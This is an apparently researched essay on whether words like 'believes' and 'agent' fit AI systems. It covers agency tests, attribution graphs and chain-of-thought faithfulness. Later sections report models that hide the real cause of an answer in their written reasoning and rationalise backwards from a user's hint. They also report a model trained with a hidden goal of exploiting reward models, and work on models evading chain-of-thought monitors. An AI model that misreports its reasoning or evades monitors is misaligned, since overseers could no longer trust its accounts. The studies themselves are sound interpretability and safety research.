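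Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave 718 people in the United States seven or eight pages to read about language models or recommendation systems. Some people read psychological wording, for example that nobody understands how the models "think", while others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, and whether it will replace doctors and teachers. On 12 of the 13 measures, the evidence favoured no difference between the two wordings, and on the remaining one it was inconclusive.

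A separate group of 97 people read warnings about AI catastrophes, and their opinion of AI's effect on society fell sharply. Their answers were about 147,000 times more probable if the reading had changed their opinions than if it had not (the Bayes factor). So the questions could detect a change in opinion.

The results for language models alone were less clear. The evidence favoured no difference on seven measures, including the developer's responsibility, but was inconclusive on the responsibility of the AI and of its user. The participants had also been reading about AI for years before the study, and one session with plainer wording may not undo the effect of that reading. Hou and colleagues suggest studying longer exposure, and the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) calls for long-term research.

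Other studies focused on blame. In *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (Petersen and Almor, 2025), 122 students read about a chatbot called "Dr. A.I." whose advice put people in hospital. In one version it "made an error", and in the other it was a tool that had generated a bad recommendation. On a scale from 1 to 100, the students rated the AI's responsibility at an average of 49.9 with the first wording and 49.1 with the second, and the company's at 72.1 and 69.3. The differences between the two wordings were tiny, about 0.02 standard deviations for the AI and 0.12 for the company.

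Petersen and Almor still report effects in statistical models that include each student's experience with AI. The first wording raised the AI's share of blame among students with little experience (p = 0.032). In the models, it also appears to have lowered the company's share (p = 0.036), although the company's average was slightly higher with that wording. The study had so few students that both results need to be replicated before anyone relies on them. In *Exploring Responsibility Attribution in Realistic Scenarios Involving Intelligent Agents*, describing an AI adviser in human or mechanical terms had no significant effect on blame by itself.

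*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) found in three studies that people who attribute a mind to an AI are more likely to blame it for wrongdoing. Perhaps a few verbs in a text aren't enough to make people see a mind in an AI if they didn't already.

Machine-like words may raise trust more than human-like ones, the opposite of what critics fear. In *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026), 862 people in Germany read an article about a medical chatbot. When the article stressed the risks of AI, describing the chatbot in machine-like terms such as precision raised trust by 0.48 points on a seven-point scale, or about 0.4 standard deviations. Human-like terms such as warmth raised it by 0.28 points, which was no longer significant after a correction for multiple tests. When the article stressed progress, neither description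 raised trust. However, both descriptions were compliments, so readers may have responded to the praise as well as to the kind of word. In a second experiment, 868 people talked to a chatbot that was either "Kai", with a human picture and a warm style, or "InfoBot". People felt more of a personal connection with Kai than with InfoBot but did not trust it more.

These experiments measured opinions, so they don't directly test the problem McDermott described, that people assume things nobody has shown because of a word. To test that, researchers could tell some readers that a model "believes" vitamin C doesn't prevent colds, and tell others only that it usually says so. Both groups would then predict whether the model would say vitamin C prevents colds when it plays a salesman. If the first group more often predicted that it wouldn't, "believes" would have misled them.

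## Describing agency by tests that do not assume a human mind

Like "believes", "agent" is a word that people first used about each other, but it may require less of a mind. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) credits Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings with the first account of AI agency as a matter of degree. In 1995 they described a weak notion, under which an agent acts on its own, interacts with other agents, responds in time to what it perceives and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. A stronger notion adds knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. Most of the weak notion concerns what a system does, so people can test it by changing the system's situation and watching what happens. Goals are the difficult part because they sound like something in a mind.

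### Goals as states restored after disturbance

Cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that developed in the mid-twentieth century, offered a way to define goals by behaviour. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) summarise the cybernetic view of an agent as a system whose behaviour adapts to achieve an objective. The usual example is a thermostat set to 20 degrees. If someone opens a window, the room cools, the thermostat switches the heater on, and the temperature returns to 20. The goal is the state that the system restores after a disturbance, so anyone can find it by disturbing the system.

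This is too weak, because a marble in a bowl also returns to the bottom after a push. Alex Flint proposed a definition in 2020 that has a similar problem. Flint counts anything that reliably ends up in one of a few target states as an optimising system. Kenton and colleagues find the proposal insightful but point out that it doesn't specify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. For example, the thermostat, the heater and the room all return to their old state together.

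The definition also leaves out preparation. Shivering raises a body's temperature after it has dropped, but a squirrel that buries nuts in autumn is preparing for a shortage that hasn't begun. *A Matter of Time* (2026), a theory of agency in living things, treats goal-directedness as activity that tends to keep a system viable, and reserves "agency" for systems that adjust their relation to their surroundings in anticipation.

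### Agents and devices

Another approach is to compare how well two kinds of description predict a system. In *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018), a device description lists which output follows each input, and an agent description names something the system maximises, from which its outputs can be worked out. Every system can be described both ways, but one description is often much simpler. "It wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why a thrown stone follows a parabola, so the stone is better described as a device. For a network that plays Go, a device description is a huge list of weights, while "it wants to win" is very short. The thermostat is on the borderline, since "heat when the room is too cold" and "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple.

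Orseau and colleagues make the comparison with Bayes's rule, which says how to revise a probability in the light of evidence. If agents and devices are equally likely at the start,

P(agent | behaviour) = *M*<sub>agent</sub> / (*M*<sub>agent</sub> + *M*<sub>device</sub>)

An observer calculates *M*<sub>agent</sub> by listing possible agents, working out how probable the observed actions would be for each, and averaging these probabilities, giving more weight to agents that seemed more plausible beforehand. *M*<sub>device</sub> is the same average over possible devices.

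They tried this on a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Each possible agent had one of the balloons as its goal and chose a best move most of the time. The possible devices reacted only to their last move and to what was in the square ahead. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable under the agent hypothesis. When it took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon that was 36 steps away, its path was still much more probable under the agent hypothesis, because a simple device would be unlikely to get there at all.

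A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. The calculation included only four possible goals, and avoiding walls was not one of them, though someone might prefer to say that the triangle wanted to do that.

### Ten steps towards a moving target

A simpler case shows how much depends on these lists. Suppose an object can move in four directions on an open grid, and somebody keeps moving a target around. An observer watches the object take ten steps, all towards the target. Under the agent hypothesis, the object is trying to reach the target but sometimes slips, so each observed step has a probability of 0.9. Under the device hypothesis, the object moves at random, so each step has a probability of 0.25. Each step therefore favours the agent hypothesis by a factor of 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, and ten steps by 3.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 366,000. If the observer started with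 odds of 1,000 to 1 against agency, the odds are now about 366 to 1 in favour.

Moving the target mattered because, if it had stayed on the right, the description "a device that nearly always moves right" would have predicted the steps just as well.

But the observer has beaten only a very poor rival. Other devices might predict the steps much better:

| Device allowed as the rival | Probability of each step | Likelihood ratio after ten steps | Final odds on agency |
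|---|---|---|---|
| Moves at random | 0.25 | about 366,000 | 366 to 1 in favour |
| Usually repeats its last move | 0.6 | about 58 | 17 to 1 against |
| Usually steps towards the strongest smell | 0.9 | 1 | 1,000 to 1 against |

If the target smells, the last device makes the same predictions as the agent, so the ten steps provide no evidence either way, and watching for longer wouldn't help.

An observer who isn't sure which device to consider can include many. Suppose there are 100 equally plausible devices, one that follows smells and 99 that move at random. After ten steps, nearly all of *M*<sub>device</sub> comes from the smell-follower, which had a weight of 1/100. The evidence for agency is therefore about 100 to 1 and can never exceed that, however many steps follow. The final odds are about 10 to 1 against agency.

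Orseau and colleagues also discuss including every device that a computer program could describe, giving shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs contain a planner and a goal, so they behave exactly as an agent would. This limits how much more probable the agent hypothesis can be than the device hypothesis, and the limit depends on how many bits it takes to describe the planner. They suggest also giving slow programs less weight, since planning takes time. But this may penalise devices so heavily that everything looks like an agent, so they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. These adjustments are reasonable, but the observer has to choose them. Orseau and colleagues accept this and call the resulting probability subjective.

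### Agents as systems that would adapt

The observer could change the grid instead of watching for longer. If she put a wall between the object and the target, a smell-follower might keep bumping into the wall, while a planner would go around it. She could also rewire the object so that its command for "left" moved it right. A fixed smell-follower would then move away from the target, but a system that learned about the change could correct for it.

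Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit is an agent because it would charge a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. They think a method that looks only at what a system actually does, like Orseau and colleagues', could mistake the rock for an agent.

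Their main example is a mouse on ice. It starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right, but it slips in the opposite direction a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

and by going left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose the ice gets worse and the mouse slips three times in four. The two probabilities swap, so a mouse that has learned about the new ice will go left, although the cheese is still usually on the right. If it always goes right, its success on the old ice may have been luck.

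The mouse needs a chance to find out about the change, for example through repeated trials. Without that chance, it could fail the test because it didn't know about the change, even if it had a goal.

A second experiment tests whether position is one of the mouse's ends or only a means to the cheese. The experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets the cheese. Once the mouse has learned this, further changes to the ice should not affect its choices if position was only a means. If they still do, position was one of its ends.

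An ordinary thermostat fails the test. If somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. Similarly, for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, they count the training process as an agent but generally not the finished policy, because nothing in the policy changes after training. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

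The definition can also give a testable meaning to the claim that a system is trying to influence people. Suppose a website recommends articles by using a model of each reader to predict clicks. If the model comes from data on past readers, a change in how articles alter people's opinions would eventually change the predicted clicks, and with them the recommendations. This is true even though the prediction starts from what the reader thought before seeing the recommendations, which might seem safer than rewarding the system for actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues say that such a system can be influencing its readers in a goal-directed way, even if nobody intended it to.

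### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

The adaptation test gives a yes or no answer. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) wanted a measure of degree. They also object that Kenton and colleagues' test relies on an undefined distinction between particular events and the lasting rules behind them, such as how slippery the ice is. People can draw the same situation with or without those rules as separate items, and the test finds an agent in only one of the two drawings.

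MacDermott and colleagues start from Dennett's intentional stance and ask how much better we can predict a system by assuming that it pursues a particular goal. They describe the goal by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number. For a single decision with *n* options, the measure, called maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG, is

MEG = max<sub>β</sub> average of [log *P*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) − log(1/*n*)]

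where *d* is the option the system chose and *P*<sub>β</sub>(*d*) is the probability that a goal-seeker would choose it. This probability is proportional to e<sup>β*U*(*d*)</sup>, where *U*(*d*) is the expected utility of the option. If β is zero, the goal-seeker chooses at random, and if β is very large, it almost always chooses the best option. Of all the policies with the same average success, this is the most random one, so it adds no assumptions about the system beyond how well it does. The measure uses whichever β predicts best.

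Suppose that there is no ice and a mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The best value of β is log 2, which predicts the 80% exactly. The average log-probability of the mouse's choices is then −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin toss, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that moves at random scores 0. One that always finds the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because the score depends on how unlikely it is that the result was an accident. A system that can't affect the outcome always scores 0.

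This calculation compares behaviour only with random choice, so the measure has the same weakness as the first row of the table above. A device that follows smells on an open grid would score as highly as a planner. MacDermott and colleagues also acknowledge that the score describes behaviour only in the situations measured, and they suggest that Kenton and colleagues' changes to the environment could help.

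### Tests on language models

A language model that fails at a task may lack the skill rather than the goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore measures whether models use the abilities they have. For example, a model might measure and stack blocks well enough that it should build the tallest possible tower 80% of the time. If it succeeds only half the time when asked to do the whole job, the shortfall suggests that it isn't using its abilities fully. Most of the models tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed on the four main tasks.

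A more recent experiment changed the environment as well. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, navigate grids one step at a time, with a complete map in text form. The model made more mistakes when the grids were larger or had more walls. But mirroring, rotating or transposing the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. So the model probably wasn't relying on a habit such as preferring to go right.

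The model could also complete one goal in order to reach another. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the target in every run. With the door removed, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. When two paths were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time.

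One could say that the model had a second goal of collecting keys, but the device description "it moves towards objects that are usually useful" might predict these results equally well. The prompt explained what keys and doors were for, and much of the text a model learns from probably treats keys as worth having. To distinguish the two descriptions, researchers could give the useless object a meaningless name, or say in the prompt that the key opens nothing. Even when told this, a model that was merely reacting to the word "key" might still go out of its way to collect it.

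Arghal and colleagues argue that behaviour alone is not enough, and they also trained classifiers to read the model's activations. These recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the target, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less about the layout and more about the next move. A map like this can help to explain mistakes. If the model goes the wrong way because its internal map puts the target in the wrong place, the mistake doesn't count against the goal. (As with the Othello network, researchers would have to change the map to show that the model uses it.)

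Switching the controls, so that "up" moved the model down, would directly test whether it meets Kenton and colleagues' definition. The model's weights are fixed, like those of any other finished network, but someone could tell it about the switch in the prompt or let it discover the switch from the results of its moves. If it adapted, it would meet the definition in that setting without retraining. In this respect, a language model is more like the mouse than the thermostat.

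### The boundary problem

All these tests require someone to decide first what the system is. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly every agent has many plausible boundaries, and that whether something counts as an agent depends on the boundary chosen and on other arbitrary choices, which together make up a reference frame. Kenton and colleagues partly agree, since whether their method labels something a decision or a goal depends on what else the model of the situation includes.

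In one example from reinforcement learning, a component called the actor chooses actions, and another, called the critic, predicts how much reward each action will bring. A detailed model of this system has two agents. The actor uses the critic's predictions to choose actions, and the critic tries to make those predictions accurate. A coarser model treats the whole system as one agent that tries to get reward. Both models are accurate, but someone who treated only the critic as an agent would wrongly conclude that the system wasn't trying to influence the reward.

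The method can also merge agents that people would consider separate. When a robot helps a person and both have the same goal, the method assigns all their decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an error and hope to fix it.

Language models make such cases common. Suppose a company uses thirty copies of one model to fix software bugs, and the copies share a notes file. If one copy crashes, another reads its notes and finishes the job, so the group recovers from a disturbance that would have stopped a single copy working alone. Without the notes file, the group might not recover, so the file may be part of the agent even though it only stores text.

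People can test where to draw such a boundary by changing the consequences of the group's actions and seeing which parts the group needs in order to adapt. For example, if one kind of fix starts to cause crashes elsewhere, the copies might notice and change their approach on their own, in which case people can leave the manager out of the description. If the copies change only after she rewrites the prompt, the system that adapts includes her, much as the thermostat's includes its designers. The best boundary may still depend on the question. The group is the right unit for predicting what happens if somebody switches off one copy, but a single copy may be the right unit for predicting its next edit.

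### Goals that shift with context

The triangle in Orseau and colleagues' grid once headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. The device hypothesis predicted this path about a trillion times better than an agent with a single fixed goal did. When the researchers allowed agents to change goals, the agent hypothesis did better than the device hypothesis by a factor of several hundred trillion. Each change of goal lowers the probability of the path, so the observer can't explain every movement by inventing a new goal. But changing what counted as an agent still reversed the verdict on the same path.

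A language model's goals may change with every prompt. MacDermott and colleagues suggest including the instruction in the description of the goal. A chatbot that plays both a doctor and a salesman would then have one goal, to follow its instructions, instead of two that conflict. Whether this helps depends on how reliably the model follows instructions, which people can measure. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) lists goal persistence as one dimension of agency, along with how rigid a system's preferences are and how independently it operates. A chatbot could pursue each prompt's goal very effectively and still have little goal persistence.

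### Having a goal and being described by one

A goal can also describe behaviour well without being the goal that produced it. MacDermott and colleagues worked out the best policies for a small grid with a cliff and a rewarded region of varying length. As the region grew from one square to four, the policy's score for the actual reward fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because success at an easier goal is weaker evidence that it was not an accident. But the score for the best-fitting goal stayed between 32 and 36. The policy always headed for the nearest rewarded squares, so the goal of reaching those particular squares described its behaviour better than the reward it was designed to maximise.

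If a system's output depends only on its input, we can always say its goal is to produce exactly those outputs, and it will score perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues therefore warn that we would learn little from measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text. The goal has to be about something other than the text, such as whether a program works or what a reader does next.

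Even a sensible goal may fit by coincidence. If the cheese always lies under a lamp, "it seeks cheese" and "it seeks light" predict the mouse's behaviour equally well until somebody moves the lamp. Means are also hard to distinguish from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through some intermediate state, it will appear at least as goal-directed towards that state as towards the outcome. For example, a mouse that has to go through a door to get cheese will also seem to want to reach the other side of the door.

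These examples won't trouble people who think having a goal just means being predictable in this way, as long as the goal still lets us predict what the system does when conditions change. Others will want to find something inside the system that represents the goal and guides its actions. MacDermott and colleagues think that examining a network's internals might eventually be a more reliable way to identify its goals than observing its behaviour. In the meantime, anyone who says a system has a goal can at least report which changes in conditions they have tried.

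### The objection that agency is not in the system

Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, think that this line of research starts from the wrong idea of agency. They argue that agency is something people attribute to each other, and sometimes to things, in particular social settings, rather than a property of an individual system. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn, who wrote in 2001 that "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". In one experiment they cite, some people treated a chatbot as an agent after talking to it and others didn't. They think researchers should study when and why people attribute agency.

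Timaite and Castelle borrow an account from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman that divides agency into flexibility and accountability. Flexibility is the capacity to control behaviour, design it to accomplish something and anticipate how others will react. Accountability means that others can praise or blame the agent, and that it can have rights and duties. Of the six definitions of agents from 1990s AI research that Timaite and Castelle examined, all included some flexibility, but only one included any form of accountability. They worry that if people accept that AI systems have more and more agency, companies will find it easier to blame the systems for harm.

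They also accept the criticism that some recent studies of deception by language models treat the model as an agent before the experiment begins, by telling it that it wants to achieve something. The same criticism could apply to the grid experiment, since the prompt gave the model its target.

One possible reply, using their own division, is that the tests in this section are meant to measure flexibility, not accountability. Whether a thermostat adapts to a cooler doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of it. The results do depend on which rivals, boundaries and variables the observer chooses, but that doesn't make them a matter of social agreement. A train passenger's speed is zero relative to her seat and 100 miles an hour relative to the track, and people who state which one they mean can measure it and agree. Giving a model a target is also fair when testing whether it will keep pursuing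 that target as conditions change, though not when asking where the goal came from.

Timaite and Castelle are right that no such test can settle who should be held responsible for what a system does. They mention that California has both granted and revoked permission for self-driving cars to operate. Revoking a permit changes the car's legal position, but the car still brakes for the same obstacles. A report on the car could therefore avoid the word "agent" and state separately what the car adapts to and which company is responsible for it.

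## What is lost when a computation is told as a story

Saying that a self-driving car saw a cyclist, wanted to avoid her and braked turns a computation into a story. A story puts events in a single sequence and gives them an actor, reasons and an outcome. In the car, several sensors may have contributed to the braking, some strongly and some hardly at all, while other parts of the program weighed against it. The story is short because it leaves this out, and because it is satisfying, it is harder to notice that anything is missing.

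### Why a story can feel like an explanation

Aristotle mentions a man who murdered Mitys of Argos and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. The murder did not make the statue fall, but the two events seem to belong together, and people who hear about them may feel that the death makes sense.

The philosopher J. David Velleman discusses this example in *Narrative Explanation* (2003) and argues that stories offer a kind of understanding that doesn't depend on causes. A story takes its audience through a familiar sequence of feelings, such as anger at a crime and then relief at its punishment. By the end, listeners know how they feel about the events as a whole. Velleman warns that they may mistake this for knowing why the events happened.

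Many stories do contain causal knowledge, though. The philosopher Arthur Danto held that a historical narrative explains a change by telling what happened between its beginning and its end. For example, in 1845 a blight ruined Ireland's potatoes, many of the poor had little else to eat, and about a million people died in the famine that followed. This summary leaves out most of what happened to millions of people, but it still helps answer what-if questions. It implies that fewer people would have died if they had eaten a wider range of food. Historians can check this against Belgium, where the same blight struck but people relied less on potatoes and far fewer died. The summary omits what the British government did, which matters a lot to anyone asking how relief could have saved more people.

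A story can be a useful short model if its links are causal and it includes what the reader needs. Readers can't judge either condition by whether the story seems to make sense, because the story of the statue seems to make sense too.

### How a model adds 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude Haiku 3.5 gets the answer and found that it instead uses two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other uses only the last digits, with a feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 leading to a feature for sums that end in 5. Together, the paths give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

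The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a table of sums. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains why the network needs such entries. A feature switches on when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold. Suppose a single feature had to switch on for every pair of digits that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each digit contributes a fixed amount, so the weighted sums for these two pairs have the same combined total as those for 1 + 3 and 2 + 4. If the first two are both above the threshold, at least one of the others must be as well, and the feature would mistakenly switch on for a pair that adds up to 4 or 6. The network avoids this by recognising narrower groups of pairs first and then combining them.

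Ameisen and colleagues tested the account by changing features in the model. When they set the features for a number ending in 6 to the negative of their normal value, the last-digit path weakened, but the estimate of about 92 mostly survived. The model confidently answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9. When they did the same to the table entry for 6 and 9, the answers spread over a range of about five numbers, as one would expect if little more than an estimate remained. Suppressing the 9 fit the account less well. It gave 91, although adding 6 to 6 would suggest 92, and the researchers warn against reading much into the exact figures.

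Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. When the researchers traced how the model got 95 in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before, so it had not switched to the method it described.

The reply is partly right, since the model does seem to have memorised the sums of single digits. But it did not carry anything or handle the tens in a separate step. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that it learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a different process, in which training adjusted its weights until the answers were right.

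The answer 98 can't show which account is correct, because the school method also gives 98 for 39 + 59. The surviving estimate is better evidence, because if the model had carried a digit, its estimate of the tens should have depended on the last digits.

A pupil who wants to learn addition can still use the model's reply, but it is more misleading for someone deciding whether to trust the model. Queloz and Beckmann treat a good explanation as a quick sign that someone will cope with unfamiliar cases. This works fairly well with people, since someone who can explain the principles of a task usually follows them too.

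In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) argue that the same inference, from explaining a task correctly to being able to do it, is risky with language models, because separate parts of a model may do the explaining and the performing. They cite an experiment in which GPT-4o correctly explained that the first and third lines of an ABAB poem must rhyme, but then completed a poem by ending the third line with "soft" when the first ended in "out". When asked, it correctly answered that the two words don't rhyme.

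### What a single line of events leaves out

Queloz and Beckmann use "polyphony" to describe how many mechanisms, some more reliable than others, contribute to a model's output. Lindsey and colleagues found several parallel paths for almost every prompt they studied. The two-step account of the Dallas example was true but incomplete, because a direct link from Dallas to Austin operated alongside the route through Texas.

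A story also tends to list reasons without showing how much each one counted. In one test, Claude read about a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had high blood pressure, abdominal pain, a headache and nausea. It had to name one other symptom to ask about, and it chose visual disturbances, a sign of a dangerous condition called preeclampsia. The trace showed that features for preeclampsia were active before the answer, although the word was not in the prompt. The pregnancy contributed most to these features, followed by the blood pressure and then the other symptoms. A sentence that lists all these facts as reasons leaves out those differences, which a reader would need to predict what the model would do if the patient had no headache.

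A weak influence on a model's answer can still decide what the answer is. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to exploit the biases of reward models, which are programs that score answers during training. One of these biases favoured recipes that included chocolate, and when asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "chocolate". Most of the influence on this answer came from a general habit of mentioning chocolate whenever the subject was food. Features about reward models had only a weak influence, but suppressing them changed the answer to "vegetables". The habit and the hidden goal each explain part of the model's answer.

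A story about a computation seldom mentions what was prevented from happening. When a user asks Claude which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers basketball, and the obvious explanation is that it remembered the fact. This explanation leaves out the features that push the model to say it can't answer. They are active by default in conversations with a user, and features for familiar names suppress them. With the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, this suppression doesn't happen, and the push to decline outweighs another path that favours naming a sport. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated the features for known answers, the model named an apparently random sport for Batkin. Someone who knew only that the model remembers facts about Jordan would not have predicted this.

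Some paths through a network matter only when another one fails. GPT-2 can complete "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, copy the name to where the model uses it. If researchers suppress one of these heads, others in later layers compensate. So even if a certain head supplied "Mary", the model might still have produced the name without it. Queloz and Beckmann also describe a 2026 study in which researchers searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections that could perform a task alone, with a penalty for reusing connections already found. The searches turned up several sets that had little in common.

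Backup paths make stories about a computation harder to test. If researchers switch off a path and the answer stays the same, the story about that path may be false, or another path may have taken over. To tell which, they can block the likely backups as well, or check whether switching off the path changed the next step in the story.

People can also judge a computation too harshly from one part of it. Someone who hears that Claude estimates 36 + 59 as about 92 might conclude that it can't really add. Queloz and Beckmann call this the heuristic exclusion fallacy. The estimate would be a bad method by itself, but the path that works out the last digit corrects it, and the two together can be reliable.

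### How researchers make and prune an attribution graph

The traces of Claude's addition and its medical answer are attribution graphs, which show how much each feature contributed to others in producing one output. They are much more detailed than a story, but researchers leave something out at each stage of making them.

The first stage is to train a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. It learns to reproduce the output of the network's neuron layers using only a few active features at a time. Each feature reads the activation at one layer and can add to the output of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude Haiku 3.5 had 30 million features. In a smaller model with 18 layers, Ameisen and colleagues replaced the neurons with the features, and the resulting model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were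 fairly hard because the researchers had removed those on which the original model was very confident.

Next, they correct the copy for the particular prompt they want to study. They add error nodes, which contain whatever the features failed to reproduce, and copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from the others. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original, though it may get there in a different way. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, and the post *What is the functional role of SAE errors* describes the need for them as a key limitation of the method.

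The researchers then calculate how much each feature contributes to each later one. For a source feature *s* and a target feature *t*, this is

A<sub>s→t</sub> = *a*<sub>s</sub> · *w*<sub>s→t</sub>

where *a*<sub>s</sub> is how active the source is and *w*<sub>s→t</sub> is the strength of the connection between them on this prompt. Adding up all the contributions to a feature gives the number that determines whether it switches on. This simple sum is possible only because the researchers hold the attention patterns fixed.

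Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and connections that most influence the output, directly or through others. Pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections.

Finally, people put similar features into groups and name them. In one prompt, the model had to complete an acronym for an organisation with "Digital" in its name. Three features responded to that word in different contexts, but only its first letter mattered here, so the researchers treated them as one. How they group features depends on the claim they want to illustrate, and none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough to replace their judgement. The resulting diagram has a few labelled boxes joined by arrows,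 which a reader can easily turn into a story.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and they say that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. No single percentage measures everything that is missing, because the 20% counts only what pruning removes, and the graph already had error nodes before pruning.

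The graphs also don't show why the model attended to one token rather than another. When Claude had to give the opposite of "small" in French, one crucial step seemed to work by changing where the model attended, so the graph could not show it. The transcoder might also represent two real steps as one, because its training rewards using few features and each feature can affect many later layers. A graph could then lack the middle step that a reader most wanted to see.

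Later work has mostly reduced the work the graphs require and extended them to longer texts. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes free software that computes the graphs and a website that displays them for selected models. It also proposes a way to group features automatically, which saves labour but can't restore anything missing from the original graph.

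*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs from whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and then one of eight questions, each designed to depend on a different paragraph. For example, a multiplication question matched a paragraph asking for step-by-step maths solutions. For all eight questions, the graph assigned the matching paragraph a larger share of the influence than it did for a neutral question. These matches were obvious by design, so it is less clear how well the method would find a subtle influence in a real conversation.

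### Reasons that models write down

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text researchers call a chain of thought. Unlike Claude's reply about carrying the 1, this text can affect the answer. But it can leave out the main reason for the answer.

In a 2023 experiment, Turpin and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, which are now very old models, example questions for which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but in their written reasoning they gave other reasons and almost never mentioned the pattern. Biases like this lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%.

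In 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length. They put hints in the prompts, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and looked at cases where the hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

Attribution graphs can sometimes show what a model did when its written steps are misleading. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude for a calculation that involved the cosine of 23,423, which it could not work out, and included an answer that the user claimed to have found. The written steps looked like an ordinary calculation, but the graph suggested that the model had worked backwards from the user's answer to a value for the cosine that would lead to it. If the next step were to multiply by 5, for instance, and the user had suggested 4,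 the model would need a cosine of 0.8.

The researchers checked this by changing the suggested answer, and the written steps consistently ended at the new one. When the calculation used the square root of 64 instead, the model always correctly computed it as 8 and gave the right final answer, whatever the user had suggested. The written reasoning looked similar in both cases, but it was misleading in the first and informative in the second. The graph did not show why the model used the suggestion, because that probably depended on attention.

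Another test is to change the written reasoning. Šekrst and Geld cite a 2023 study in which researchers cut it short or inserted mistakes into it, and the model often gave the same answer. In those cases, the answer can't have depended on the steps the researchers removed or changed.

These results come mostly from tasks where the model didn't need to write anything down. A model can copy an answer from a hint without written working, just as most adults can add 36 and 59 without paper. Emmons and colleagues (2025), in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, therefore distinguish reasoning that justifies an answer from reasoning a model needs to compute it. They repeated earlier experiments with harder versions of the behaviour the model was supposed to hide, so that it had to work through the steps in writing. The written reasoning then revealed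 what it was doing. Models could learn to disguise this, but only with a lot of help, such as detailed strategies written by people or repeated training against the program that monitored them.

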